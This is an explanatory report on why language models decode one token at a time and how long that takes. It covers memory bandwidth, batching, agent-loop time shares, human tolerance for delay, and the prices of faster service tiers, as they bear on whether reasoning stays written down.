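# Serial decoding latency and the pressure to move AI reasoning out of text

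## Why does a language model reason one token at a time, and how long does each token take?

Serial decoding latency is the delay that arises because a language model writes text one piece, or token, at a time, and each token has to wait for the one before it. The delay was a small nuisance when models gave short replies, but it grew when developers began training them to write out long reasoning before answering. People who oversee AI systems value this reasoning because it helps them understand how a model reached an answer or why it took an action, while people waiting for the answer mostly want it sooner. Faster chips, shorter reasoning, or reasoning that the model does internally and never writes down can ease this conflict. Developers' choice among these options depends partly on how long the writing takes, which a few simple equations estimate fairly well.

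### Tokens, layers and forward passes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by large tables of numbers set during training (the model's weights, or parameters) and mixes in information from earlier tokens through an operation called attention. The vectors passed between layers, called hidden states, hold the intermediate results of the computation and never appear as text. The model uses the last layer's output vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it ordinarily produces one new token.

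A forward pass has a fixed length. A model with 100 layers performs 100 layers of successive computation on a hard question and 100 on an easy one, and some problems need more successive steps than that. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, gets round the limit. A model that could not work out 17 × 24 in one pass could write "17 × 20 = 340", then "17 × 4 = 68", and then add the two. The later passes start from 340 and 68 because those numbers now stand in the input with the rest of the text. (Current models can do this particular sum in one pass; harder problems follow the same pattern.)

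### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

Serving a request has two phases. Ma and Patterson (2026) stress in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, a paper from Google, that the two phases load a chip very differently. In the first phase, prefill, the model reads the input. All the input tokens are available from the start, and attention draws only on earlier tokens, so each layer can process the whole input together before the next layer begins. An input of 10,000 tokens therefore gets through a 100-layer model in about 100 successive layer-steps, each processing all 10,000 tokens in parallel.

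Decoding, the writing of the output, happens one token at a time. Token 501 cannot enter the first layer until the software has chosen it, which can happen only after token 500 has come out of the last layer. In a model with 100 layers, writing 10,000 tokens therefore takes 10,000 forward passes, or a million successive layer-steps, while reading 10,000 tokens takes a hundred.

To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every pass, the serving software saves two vectors for each token at each layer, a key and a value, which later tokens need for attention. This store, called the key-value cache, lets hidden information flow from earlier tokens to later ones, but only to the same layer or higher layers. For example, what the model saved at layer 40 for an earlier token feeds layer 40 of a later one, and through it the layers above. Only the chosen token returns from the top of the stack of layers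 to the bottom. In an ordinary model, any chain of computation longer than the stack therefore has to pass through written text, in sequence.

### The timing equation

The time a user waits for a complete response is roughly

**response time = queueing + prefill + (tokens written × time per token)**

with a short network delay on top. Alderson (2026), in *Making agents fast*, gives an illustrative case: about 1.6 seconds for the network, the queue and prefill, then 600 tokens over 6 seconds, which is 100 tokens per second or 10 milliseconds (ms) each. The wait before anything comes back is the time to first token.

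Reasoning increases the total time because the model has to write the tokens of its working as well as those of the answer. If the provider hides the working, the user sees nothing until it is finished, and the first token of the *answer* can take many times as long to appear as the first token the model generates. Alderson warns that developers tend to compare tokens per second and forget the number of tokens, even though a model on a fast service tier with its reasoning budget at maximum will take far longer than one on a slow tier with a low budget.

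Prefill has become easier to avoid. When a conversation continues, the server can keep the key-value cache from the previous turn and process only the new text. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that coding agents and similar long, many-turn workloads now dominate serving traffic, and that over 95% of the input in its benchmark of such traffic was already in the cache. The server can't skip output tokens in a similar way, because they haven't been computed yet.

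### Why moving data takes longer than arithmetic

For a single user, the time per token depends mainly on how fast the chip can read the model's weights from memory, and very little on how fast it can calculate. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, running on an Nvidia A100. The weights take up 14 gigabytes (GB), which is too much to fit in the processor itself, so they are kept in high-bandwidth memory beside it and the processor must read all of them on every forward pass. At the A100's 2,039 GB per second, this takes about 7 ms. The arithmetic for one token is about 14 billion operations, which the chip can perform in under 0.05 ms, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

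The imbalance arises because, during decoding, the chip fetches each weight and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts this at about two operations per byte of weights. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, estimates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* that most graphics processors (GPUs) can perform around 300 multiplications in the time they take to read one weight. Prefill uses this capacity well because thousands of tokens share each weight the chip reads, but decoding for a single user leaves nearly all of that capacity unused.

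Now take a larger model, purely as an illustration. Suppose it uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at one byte each, and runs on eight chips with 8 terabytes (TB) per second of memory bandwidth apiece, the figure that *Helix Parallelism* (2025) assumes for a single GPU. Together the chips read 64 TB per second, so

100 GB ÷ 64,000 GB per second ≈ 1.6 ms.

More arithmetic power would not bring a forward pass on this system below that floor, because by Pope's ratio the multiplications need only about 5 microseconds. The floor is in line with *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits of decoding, which estimates that systems with current memory level off at about 750 tokens per second per user for Llama-405B, or 1.3 ms per token.

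The key-value cache adds to the reading, and it grows with every token. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) gives its size in one layer as

2 × (key-value heads) × (numbers per head) × (tokens so far) × 2 bytes,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention operation. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, this comes to 4,096 bytes per token per layer. At 512 tokens the cache is trivial beside the weights. The same paper profiled another small model, Qwen3-8B, and found that the cache accounted for 0.5% of everything read per step at 512 tokens and 24.2% at about 32,000. So long reasoning slows itself down: each written step becomes something that all later steps have to read again. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes reasoning workloads as pushing the text per request from thousands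 of tokens towards hundreds of thousands or a million, and in that range the cache can rival the weights.

Hardware trends offer limited relief, since neither Ma and Patterson nor Pope sees memory bandwidth catching up with arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson report that Nvidia's 64-bit arithmetic speed rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to widen. But Pope finds that the ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth has been reasonably stable over the last few chip generations.

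### Delays between chips and in software

Splitting the example model over eight chips made reading its weights faster, but chips that share a layer each hold only part of the result and must exchange their parts before the next layer can begin. *Inference economics of language models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a base delay of 30 microseconds for one such exchange on a machine with Nvidia H100 chips, even when the message is a single byte. In the usual way of splitting a model, the chips exchange results twice per layer, so a model with 100 layers needs 200 exchanges, which take 6 ms per token. That is almost four times as long as the example needs to read its weights. Adding more chips shortens the reading time but does not reduce this delay, and may increase it.

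Ma and Patterson likewise argue that, because decoding sends small messages very often, the delay on each message matters more than the volume the network can carry. Epoch AI calculates that without such delays an operator could quadruple speed for every doubling of cost per token, more or less indefinitely. Once the delays are included, paying more per token adds much less speed. Speed then rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth doubles it, and it falls with the square root of model size. Epoch AI calls these rough rules, and they describe models that use all their weights for every token.

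Software also adds to the time each token takes. A forward pass consists of many small programs that the host computer has to launch on the GPU one after another. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured decoding for a single user and found that a modest chip, Nvidia's L4, reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached 27%. The H100 read from memory so quickly that the launches became the bottleneck. Memory bandwidth therefore doesn't fully explain the time per token, though this matters mainly when a fast chip serves a single user, because each step is then short enough for fixed overheads to be noticeable.

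### Sharing the chips

Almost nobody has eight data-centre chips to themselves. Operators process many users' requests together in a batch, so that each weight, once fetched, serves all of them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast (whose host is an investor in MatX) Pope reduces the effect to two quantities. One decoding step takes at least as long as the larger of

- (users × parameters used per token) ÷ arithmetic speed
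- (size of all weights read + users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

The cost of a token is the cost of renting the chips for the time it takes to generate, divided by the number of users served at once. With one user, a single token bears the whole cost of fetching the weights. More users share that cost, so the cost per token falls steeply until arithmetic or cache reading becomes the main expense. Pope says that serving users one at a time can be a thousand times more expensive, and estimates that a model built like DeepSeek's reaches the balance point at around 2,000 simultaneous users. Each user has a separate cache, however, so adding users doesn't spread out the cost of reading it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that memory bandwidth limits attention however large the batch.

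Sharing the chips among many users makes each user wait longer per token, partly because of a design called mixture of experts, which most large models now use. Such a model holds many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few for each token; DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion parameters. A large batch of different texts uses nearly all the blocks, so the chips have to read the entire model at every step. If the example model used 100 billion of its trillion parameters per token, a full batch would raise its minimum time per token from 1.6 ms to 15.6 ms.

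Pope reaches a similar figure a different way, by dividing a chip's memory capacity by its bandwidth. Operators fill the memory with weights and caches, and each step reads all of it once. For Nvidia's Rubin chips, reading 288 GB at about 20 TB per second takes roughly 15 ms, and he treats 15 to 20 ms as typical across several generations. He compares the system to a train that leaves every 20 ms, full or not. A request that just misses one step waits 20 ms for the next, which takes another 20 ms, so its first step finishes at most 40 ms after it arrives.

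At 15 ms per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 150 seconds. At the 1.6 ms floor they would take 16.

Current services take somewhat less than 15 ms per token. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists Anthropic's leading public model, at its highest reasoning setting, at 103 tokens per second, or 9.7 ms per token. The true interval is probably a little shorter, because Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines output speed over the whole request, including the time to first token. Providers can also generate more than one token per pass, so the time per token is not necessarily the time per pass. At the listed speed, 10,000 tokens take about 97 seconds, which is the same order of magnitude as the estimate. The wait for the first token of the answer is longer, at 231.55 seconds, because of the amount of reasoning.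 That is enough time to generate about 24,000 tokens at the listed speed.

### Latency, throughput and cost

Engineers distinguish three measures that the word "speed" conflates. Latency is how long one user waits. Throughput is how many tokens the whole system produces per second. Cost per token depends on throughput and on the price of hardware and electricity. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured how these trade off as more users share one Nvidia B300 running a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with about 16,000 tokens of text per user.

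| Users | Time between a user's tokens | Total tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 ms | 445 | 994 mJ |
| 4 | 2.95 ms | 1,284 | 459 mJ |
| 8 | 4.09 ms | 1,830 | 382 mJ |
| 16 | 6.35 ms | 2,346 | 347 mJ |

Going from one user to sixteen multiplies throughput by more than five and cuts the energy per token by almost two thirds, but a user who needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning waits 64 seconds instead of 22. The two researchers are developing a specialised chip to compete with the B300, which gives them a reason to emphasise its weaknesses. They also attribute more than a millisecond of the time per token to software overhead that they think careful tuning could reduce. Still, the direction of the trade-off between throughput and waiting time agrees with Pope's equations.

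Reusing a stored cache cuts prefill time and cost but doesn't change the time for each new token. Spreading a model over more chips shortens the wait but raises the cost, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging results. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the paper behind Epoch AI's figures, Erdil (2025) searched over batch sizes and ways of splitting a model to find the fastest service possible at each price. The result is a curve showing the tradeoff between speed and price.

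Providers now let customers choose a point on that curve. When Pope gave his lecture in April 2026, his host described fast modes that delivered tokens 2.5 times as quickly for six times the price. In November, Anthropic offered up to 2.5 times the speed for double the price, $80 per million output tokens instead of $40 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At the listed standard speed of 103 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 97 seconds and cost 40 cents. The faster option would cut the time to as little as 39 seconds and cost 80 cents. Pope expects a "slow mode" to save little, because once a batch is large enough to share out the cost of the weights, the remaining cost comes from each user's own arithmetic and cache, which waiting longer does not reduce.

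## How much of an agent's running time goes on generating tokens?

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web search, a database or a computer terminal. The model reasons about what to do, calls a tool and reads the result, and it repeats this agent loop until the task is done. A chatbot's user waits for the model to write once, while an agent's user waits for it to write on every turn and for the tools to run in between. In most of the workloads that researchers timed in 2026, the model's work took more than half of the running time, and most of that work was decoding. The model's share ranges from a tenth or less to nearly all of the running time, and it limits how much time an agent could save by reasoning less.

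### One turn of the loop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a typical case. As Yu and Nathan (2026) describe in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, when a user asks Codex to fix a bug, it searches the code for relevant files, reads them, edits the code and runs tests. This takes dozens of requests to the model, which can add up to minutes of waiting. In its account of how the agent loop works, OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single instruction, and that the text the model has to read grows with the conversation.

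Every turn follows the same order:

1. The model reads whatever is new since the last turn, usually the result of a tool call. This is the prefill phase, and the cache covers the older text.
2. The model writes out its reasoning.
3. It writes the tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a search query.
4. The agent's software runs the tool while the model waits.
5. The software adds the result to the text, and the next turn begins.

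In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) timed these steps for Qwen3-32B, an open model, on BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires an agent to search the web and open pages. They found that the average turn lasted about 24 seconds. The model spent 13.3 seconds reasoning and 0.6 seconds writing the tool call, the tools took 8.9 seconds, and prefill and other overheads took 1.5 seconds.

A whole run is a series of such turns. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JS2*, express its length as

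**total time = sum over turns of (queueing + model time + tool time)**

where the last turn needs no tool time if the model answers instead of calling a tool. The number of turns depends heavily on the application. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, counted the model calls that eight agent applications made per request. A question-answering program that plans its tool calls in advance averaged 2.4, a coding agent 17 and a research agent 70. The research agent's calls don't all add to the wait, because it runs about 20 searches at a time and summarises the results in parallel, so only the slowest branch holds up the rest. Even for one application the count is hard to predict. When Wang and colleagues gave the coding agent the same requests twice, with the same random seed, the number of calls per request differed by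 12.9 on average.

### Why streaming does not help

Chatbots hide much of their decoding time by streaming text as the model writes it, so a person can read the first sentence while the model is writing the tenth. When an agent searches, however, the search engine can't use half a query, and the model writes the query last, after all its reasoning. Manohararajah and Thangarasa conclude that the time to complete the whole turn matters for an agent, not the time to first token. They estimate that a small model taking about 2 ms per token needs two to three seconds for a turn of a thousand tokens and half a minute for a case of fifteen turns, excluding time for the tools. Software can sometimes predict the tool call early and start the tool while the model is still reasoning, as Bai and colleagues propose. The final answer can still stream to the user.

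Most of what the model writes during a turn is reasoning. Manohararajah and Thangarasa examined eight customer-service episodes in which their 4-billion-parameter model handled cases such as rebooking a flight or restoring a traveller's mobile data. The model wrote 123,677 tokens over 108 turns. Reasoning made up 86% of them, and the rest were tool calls and replies to the customer. The share of reasoning in individual episodes ranged from 73% to 91%.

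The two researchers are arguing for their own chip and chose these episodes for their heavy reasoning, so a random sample of agent runs would probably give a figure lower than 86%. In the BrowseComp runs, reasoning took an even higher share of decoding time, about 95%, because a search query is very short compared with the thinking that leads up to it.

### How busy the server is

Wang and colleagues recorded runs of their eight applications and replayed them at different request rates on a server with two Nvidia H100 chips, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Each replay keeps the recorded number of generated tokens and the recorded duration of each tool call, so differences between replays come from the server rather than the agent's choices.

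When the server had spare capacity, decoding took between 60% and 98% of the time from request to answer across eight applications. Prefill took 4% on average in seven of them. In the eighth, a research agent called DeerFlow, it took up to 23%. DeerFlow's prompts are long, and each starts with a timestamp that changes on every call, which prevents the server from reusing its cache.

At higher request rates, calls had to wait for space on the server, and under heavy overload this queueing took up to 69% of the total time. Agents can put particular strain on a server because it may delete an agent's cache to make room for other users while the agent waits for a tool. The server then has to process the whole conversation again when the tool returns. For the coding agent, the share of input found in the server's cache fell from 91% at low request rates to under 4% at high ones. Wen and colleagues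 also found that the main delay shifts from decoding to queueing as more tasks run at once.

Long reasoning still matters on a full server, because each extra token keeps a request in memory longer and delays the requests behind it. An operator can shorten the queue by adding servers, but this doesn't reduce the time a request spends decoding.

### How slow the tools are

The kind of task affects the model's share of running time at least as much as the load does. Wen and colleagues found that the model took 99.87% of the time on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises where the main tool runs the finished code, and 60% to 72% on three sets of questions that required web searches. Bai and colleagues measured tool time directly and found that it took up 16% of the run on customer-service tasks, 19% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 37% on BrowseComp. The customer-service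 figure depends on the two-second delay they assumed for simulated tools.

Other studies found larger shares for tools. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) attributes 62% of the time to tools in question answering that searches a local document collection, and an average of 39% across three coding benchmarks. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest comparison, covering ten applications with the same measurement tools. In five of them, work outside the language model took the largest share of the time or roughly tied with the model for it.

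| Workload | What the tools do | Share of time in tools | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming exercises | Run the finished code | about 0.1% | Wen and colleagues |
| Customer service | Query a database (simulated) | 16% | Bai and colleagues |
| General-assistant questions | Search the web | 19% | Bai and colleagues |
| Multi-step factual questions | Search the web | 28–40% | Wen and colleagues |
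| Hard web research | Search and open pages | 37% | Bai and colleagues |
| Coding benchmarks | Run terminal commands | 39% | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* |
| Questions on local documents | Search a document collection | 62% | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* |
| Operating a desktop computer | Run the desktop | over 70% | Chang and colleagues |
| Machine-learning research | Run experiments | 90% | Chang and colleagues |

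(For Wen and colleagues, the table gives whatever time remained after model inference.)

A few very slow tool calls account for much of the tool time, so the averages can mislead. On BrowseComp the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, while the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. Tools finished within two seconds in 83% of turns. On a typical turn the agent therefore spent far longer writing than waiting for a tool, even though tools took more than a third of the total time. Some agents spend most turns waiting. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) reports a system in which a model call took about 3 seconds and a Google search took about 80, including the time to open and read several pages.

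Even within a single agent, either the model or the tools can take most of the time, depending on the request. When Chang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, six types of request, the model took up to 90% of the time on some, such as questions about films, and tools took up to 84% on others, such as questions involving maps. The split also depends on the model's speed. In a research agent, they replaced a model that wrote 51 tokens per second with one that wrote 21, for both summarising and report writing. The models' share of the time rose from 38% to 49%, and the total time for the whole set of tasks rose from 10 hours to 14. With the desktop agent, serving four requests together instead of one raised the time per token from 7 to 30 ms, and the model then caused more delay than the desktop.

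### What each study counts

*AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that the model took only 40–45% of coding agents' running time, well below the other coding figures. Most of the gap comes from setup, because the study's total includes the time spent preparing the agent and its container (an isolated environment for running code), which was 31–48%. Without setup, tools took an average of 20% of the time with one model and 35% with another, which leaves 65–80% for the models. Most of the tool time went on terminal commands, especially running tests.

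*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) divides running time into only model time and tool time, and attributes 71–98% to the model. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) has a separate category for the harness, the software that runs the loop. The harness took up to 9% of the time, and tools took 13–48%. Model time can include prefill and queueing as well as decoding, so decoding's share may be lower than the model's, and only some of these studies separate the two.

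Agents also generate tokens for purposes other than choosing the next step, such as summarizing a long session. Chang and colleagues examined a day of traffic from a deployed coding agent, covering 35,037 sessions. When a session's text grew too long, the agent had a model replace it with a summary. This happened 3,170 times, and each summary took an average of 156 seconds and about 5,000 tokens to write. An agent that stopped writing out its reasoning would need such summaries less often, but would still need them when tool results filled the available space.

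### What removing the reasoning would save

Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a process gets faster. If a part takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s).**

Removing a part that takes a fraction *p* of the running time makes the run 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times as fast. For an agent's reasoning, *p* is decoding's share of the run multiplied by reasoning's share of decoding. If decoding takes 60% of the run and 86% of the decoded tokens are reasoning, *p* is 0.60 × 0.86 = 0.516, and removing all the reasoning makes the run 1 ÷ 0.484 ≈ 2.1 times as fast.

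| Decoding's share of the run | Half the reasoning removed | All the reasoning removed | Every token written twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.7× | 6.4× | 2.0× |
| 60% | 1.35× | 2.1× | 1.4× |
| 30% | 1.15× | 1.35× | 1.2× |

The example combines figures from different studies. The 86% comes from Manohararajah and Thangarasa's eight episodes, and the decoding shares of 98% and 60% come from Wang and colleagues, who used different applications and a different model. The 30% represents tool-heavy work such as operating a desktop. The calculation also assumes that a share of tokens equals the same share of decoding time, which is only approximately right because later tokens take slightly longer.

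In the BrowseComp runs, all from a single study, reasoning took 54.6% of the total time. Removing it would make the agent 2.2 times as fast, close to the middle row of the table. Eliminating the wait for tools instead would make it 1.6 times as fast, which is the maximum speedup Bai and colleagues calculate for their method.

Writing every token twice as fast saves more time than removing half the reasoning, because the tool calls and the answer also take less time to write. With these figures, a model that wrote about seven times as fast (1 ÷ 0.14) would finish as soon as one that did no reasoning, however much of the run decoding takes up. Moving the reasoning into hidden states would save less than removing it, since the hidden computation also takes time.

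All of this assumes the agent takes the same number of turns. An agent that thinks less before acting may make more mistakes and need more turns to correct them. Wang and colleagues found that in most of their applications a small proportion of runs took far longer than the rest (the 95th percentile was as much as 6.6 times the median), mainly because an agent kept calling the model and its tools without making progress. In the middle row of the table, removing the reasoning would save almost nothing if it doubled the number of turns. In the bottom row, 35% more turns would cancel the gain.

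Faster decoding also makes the remaining delays a larger share of running time. If the model in the BrowseComp runs had generated text ten times as fast, the tools' share would have risen from 37% to about 75%. According to InfoQ (2026), as OpenAI's models became faster, the repeated network requests between an agent and the server became a dominant source of delay. OpenAI replaced them with a connection that stays open, and reports that this cut latency by up to 40%.

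People also cause delays. In the deployed coding agent that Chang and colleagues examined, the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime running the model or its tools. For much of the rest, the agent was waiting for someone to approve an action or give the next instruction, usually for one to ten minutes at a time and sometimes overnight. An agent that worked instantly would have shortened the median session by only a fifth, though a user watching it work would notice a much bigger difference.

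## How much delay do people and machines accept?

Acceptable delay ranges from about a millisecond for the motors of a robot arm to several hours for a job that an agent runs overnight. A person waiting for a reply will accept a delay of between a fraction of a second and about a minute, depending on the task. At their listed speeds, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 takes about 97 seconds to generate ten thousand tokens of reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes more than four minutes. Both times are too long for nearly every use in which someone is waiting.

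### Replies on a screen

Interface designers have long used three rough limits for response time. A response within 0.1 seconds seems instant, a delay of up to about a second lets users keep their train of thought, and after about 10 seconds their attention drifts. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) treat these limits as approximate ranges in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. In one experiment they review, adding half a second to every action in a data-visualisation program led people to explore less of the data and make fewer or poorer observations about it. Search engine users notice delays above about a second and prefer the page that loads faster, even when the content is identical.

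People accept longer delays in conversation than in direct control. Someone dragging an object across a screen needs a response within about 0.2 seconds, but a short pause between messages can feel like ordinary turn-taking. An early analysis by Miller suggested that a pause of about four seconds is enough to disrupt a conversation with a computer.

Tan and colleagues had 240 crowdworkers each complete three writing or advice tasks using a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each reply, with the same delay throughout for each person, and the text then appeared at 25 tokens per second. The delay made no clear difference to what people did, such as how many prompts they sent, but those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies less thoughtful and less useful than did those who waited 9 or 20 seconds. Participants often took the delay as a sign that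 the chatbot was thinking, though some who had long waits became frustrated or doubted its reliability.

So a pause can improve people's opinion of a chatbot, at least up to 20 seconds. Tan and colleagues cite a similar finding for image generators, whose users sometimes rated identical pictures more highly after a longer wait. But the crowdworkers had no faster chatbot to switch to, and none of them had experienced the other delays. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what customers would choose, and it doesn't cover waits of several minutes.

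### Reasoning the reader cannot see

Streaming makes long answers bearable because people read slowly enough that they wait only for the answer to begin. An adult reads about four words a second, or roughly five tokens, so even 25 tokens per second is well above reading speed.

Reasoning models lose most of the advantage of streaming when the provider hides the reasoning or shows only a summary, because the reader then gets nothing useful until the reasoning ends.

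Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's model as taking 267 seconds to produce the first token of its answer at its highest reasoning setting, and 3.3 seconds at its lowest. At the listed speed of 39 tokens per second, the model could generate about 10,000 tokens in 267 seconds. That delay is also 13 times the longest one in the chatbot experiment.

Summaries help a little, though they don't make the answer arrive sooner. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increased users' trust. A summary can also reveal early on that the model has misunderstood the question, so the user can stop it. Showing the full reasoning would give the user something to read, but someone reading five tokens per second would need more than half an hour to read 10,000 tokens, and most people only want the answer.

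For most readers, then, long reasoning is mainly a delay. If a model did the same reasoning faster, or without writing it down, they would see the same screen sooner. Leaving the reasoning unwritten would hurt whoever monitors it and the users who check it.

### Speech

Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about 0.2 seconds between question and answer. Averages by language ranged from almost zero in Japanese to just under half a second in Danish. People manage this by preparing their reply while the other person is still talking. A model that waits for the end of the question and generates 100 tokens per second could write 20 tokens in 0.2 seconds, but speech recognition and synthesis would use up some of that time.

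People accept longer gaps from machines than from other people. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk to nine characters in a virtual shop, hotel and museum, who took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to reply. Longer delays made the experience worse, and people found them harder to bear beyond 4 seconds. This fits earlier research they review, in which replies began to feel unnatural after 2 seconds and silences of more than 4 seconds disrupted the conversation. Listeners can take a silence of 4.5 to 5 seconds as a negative answer.

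Maslych and colleagues also varied what the character did during the pause. Some characters stood still, some had a rotating icon over their heads and a processing sound, and others made a thoughtful gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see". The gesture and phrase made the delay seem shorter, especially when it was long, while the icon and sound had no significant effect. A spoken filler can therefore give a model time for perhaps a few hundred tokens of reasoning. We can't tell from this experiment how much people would gain from a reply at human speed, because the system took at least 1.5 seconds to respond.

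### Robots and vehicles

A robot repeatedly reads its sensors, computes a command and sends it to its motors. The controllers that hold a robot arm's joints in position typically complete this cycle about 1,000 times a second, which leaves one millisecond for each. Software that turns camera images into movements usually issues commands 10 to 50 times a second, or every 20 to 100 milliseconds. A self-driving car typically updates its planned path about 10 times a second.

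These deadlines are stricter than the limits on how long a person will wait. If the next command is late, the machine has to repeat the old one, follow a plan it made earlier or stop. A car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres during a 100-millisecond cycle. It would travel almost 3 kilometres while Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 10,000 tokens at its listed speed, and almost 8 kilometres while GPT-6 Astra wrote the same number at its own.

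The cycle time doesn't limit every decision a robot makes. A household robot can take several seconds to decide which cup to pick up if a faster controller keeps it balanced. A robot can also plan a second of movement at once, which allows more time for each plan but makes it slower to react to anything unexpected. Robots can have time for written reasoning in slow decisions, but they have little or none in fast ones.

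### Coding agents

How much delay is acceptable from a coding agent depends on whether someone is waiting for it. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Code recommend fast mode for live debugging and rapid code changes, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks and automated pipelines. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* also advises against using the faster service for large asynchronous jobs, which often do not need it.

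One case can turn into the other, because people stop watching. According to Tan and colleagues, people become likely to switch to another task after around 15 seconds. In Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra takes an average of 22.2 minutes per task at its highest reasoning setting, and few people would sit through that. Once they have turned to something else, finishing a few minutes earlier may not help them. A speed-up is probably most valuable when it brings the wait below the point at which people switch tasks, so cutting a wait from 30 seconds to 12 could help more than cutting one from 22 minutes to 9.

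Speed can still matter for unattended jobs if someone needs the result before starting the next one. OpenAI describes researchers who used to launch experiments overnight and review them in the morning. With Ultrafast, its fastest service, they can go through several rounds in a working day. In another account, OpenAI says its engineers use Ultrafast by default when something breaks, because the problem may grow while they wait for an answer. Both accounts promote a product OpenAI sells, so they are better evidence of where speed is useful than of how much it is worth.

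According to Quilici and colleagues, business customers' spending on OpenAI's agents overtook their spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. The agent spending includes both jobs that run unattended and sessions in which someone is waiting.

### What customers pay for speed

Anthropic and OpenAI each charge extra to run the same model faster. Anthropic's fast mode offers up to 2.5 times the speed for double the price. The gain is mainly in output tokens per second rather than time to first token, according to the company's developer guide, *Fast mode*. OpenAI's fast mode also offers up to 2.5 times the speed (OpenAI's *Fast mode*) and costs twice the standard rate (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

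OpenAI's Ultrafast mode runs on chips from Cerebras, which specialises in fast inference. It runs an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, shows that Ultrafast costs six times the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, it costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

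The average Intelligence Index task gives a rough price for each minute saved. GPT-6 Astra takes 22.2 minutes and costs $6.24 per task at its highest reasoning setting.

| Service | Time | Cost | Extra cost per minute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.2 minutes | $6.24 | – |
| Fast (2.5× speed, 2× price) | 8.9 minutes | $12.48 | $0.47 |
| Ultrafast (14× speed, 6× price) | 1.6 minutes | $37.44 | $1.51 |

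In the Fast row, each hour saved costs $28, which is less than many software developers earn in an hour. The Ultrafast row assumes that GPT-6 Astra speeds up as much as GPT-5.6 Sol does. Ultrafast would then save 7.3 minutes more than Fast for about $25 more, or about $205 per hour saved.

These are best cases, because they assume that the whole task is decoding and that the customer gets the maximum speed-up. If decoding took only 60% of the time, Fast would save 8 minutes at 78 cents a minute. WorkOS, a software company, timed an earlier OpenAI model on one task, running it four times at each speed. The faster service cut the median time from 1,544 to 1,052 seconds, a speed-up of only 1.47 times, while the estimated cost rose from $10.73 to $20.36. Each minute saved cost about $1.17, or $70 an hour. More recent traffic looks closer to the advertised figure. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*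 lists 84 tokens per second for requests through Vercel's own gateway, about twice the standard speed that Artificial Analysis measured, though the two companies measure different requests.

OpenAI also offers discounts to customers who are willing to wait. For GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models, it takes 30% off background requests that it has up to two hours to complete, and 40% off those with an eight-hour window. On a task that would otherwise cost $6.24, the larger discount is worth $2.50, or about 31 cents for each hour of the window. Customers who take that offer value an hour's delay at roughly a hundredth of what the Fast row implies. The discount also reflects OpenAI's costs, since flexible jobs can run on chips that would otherwise be idle.

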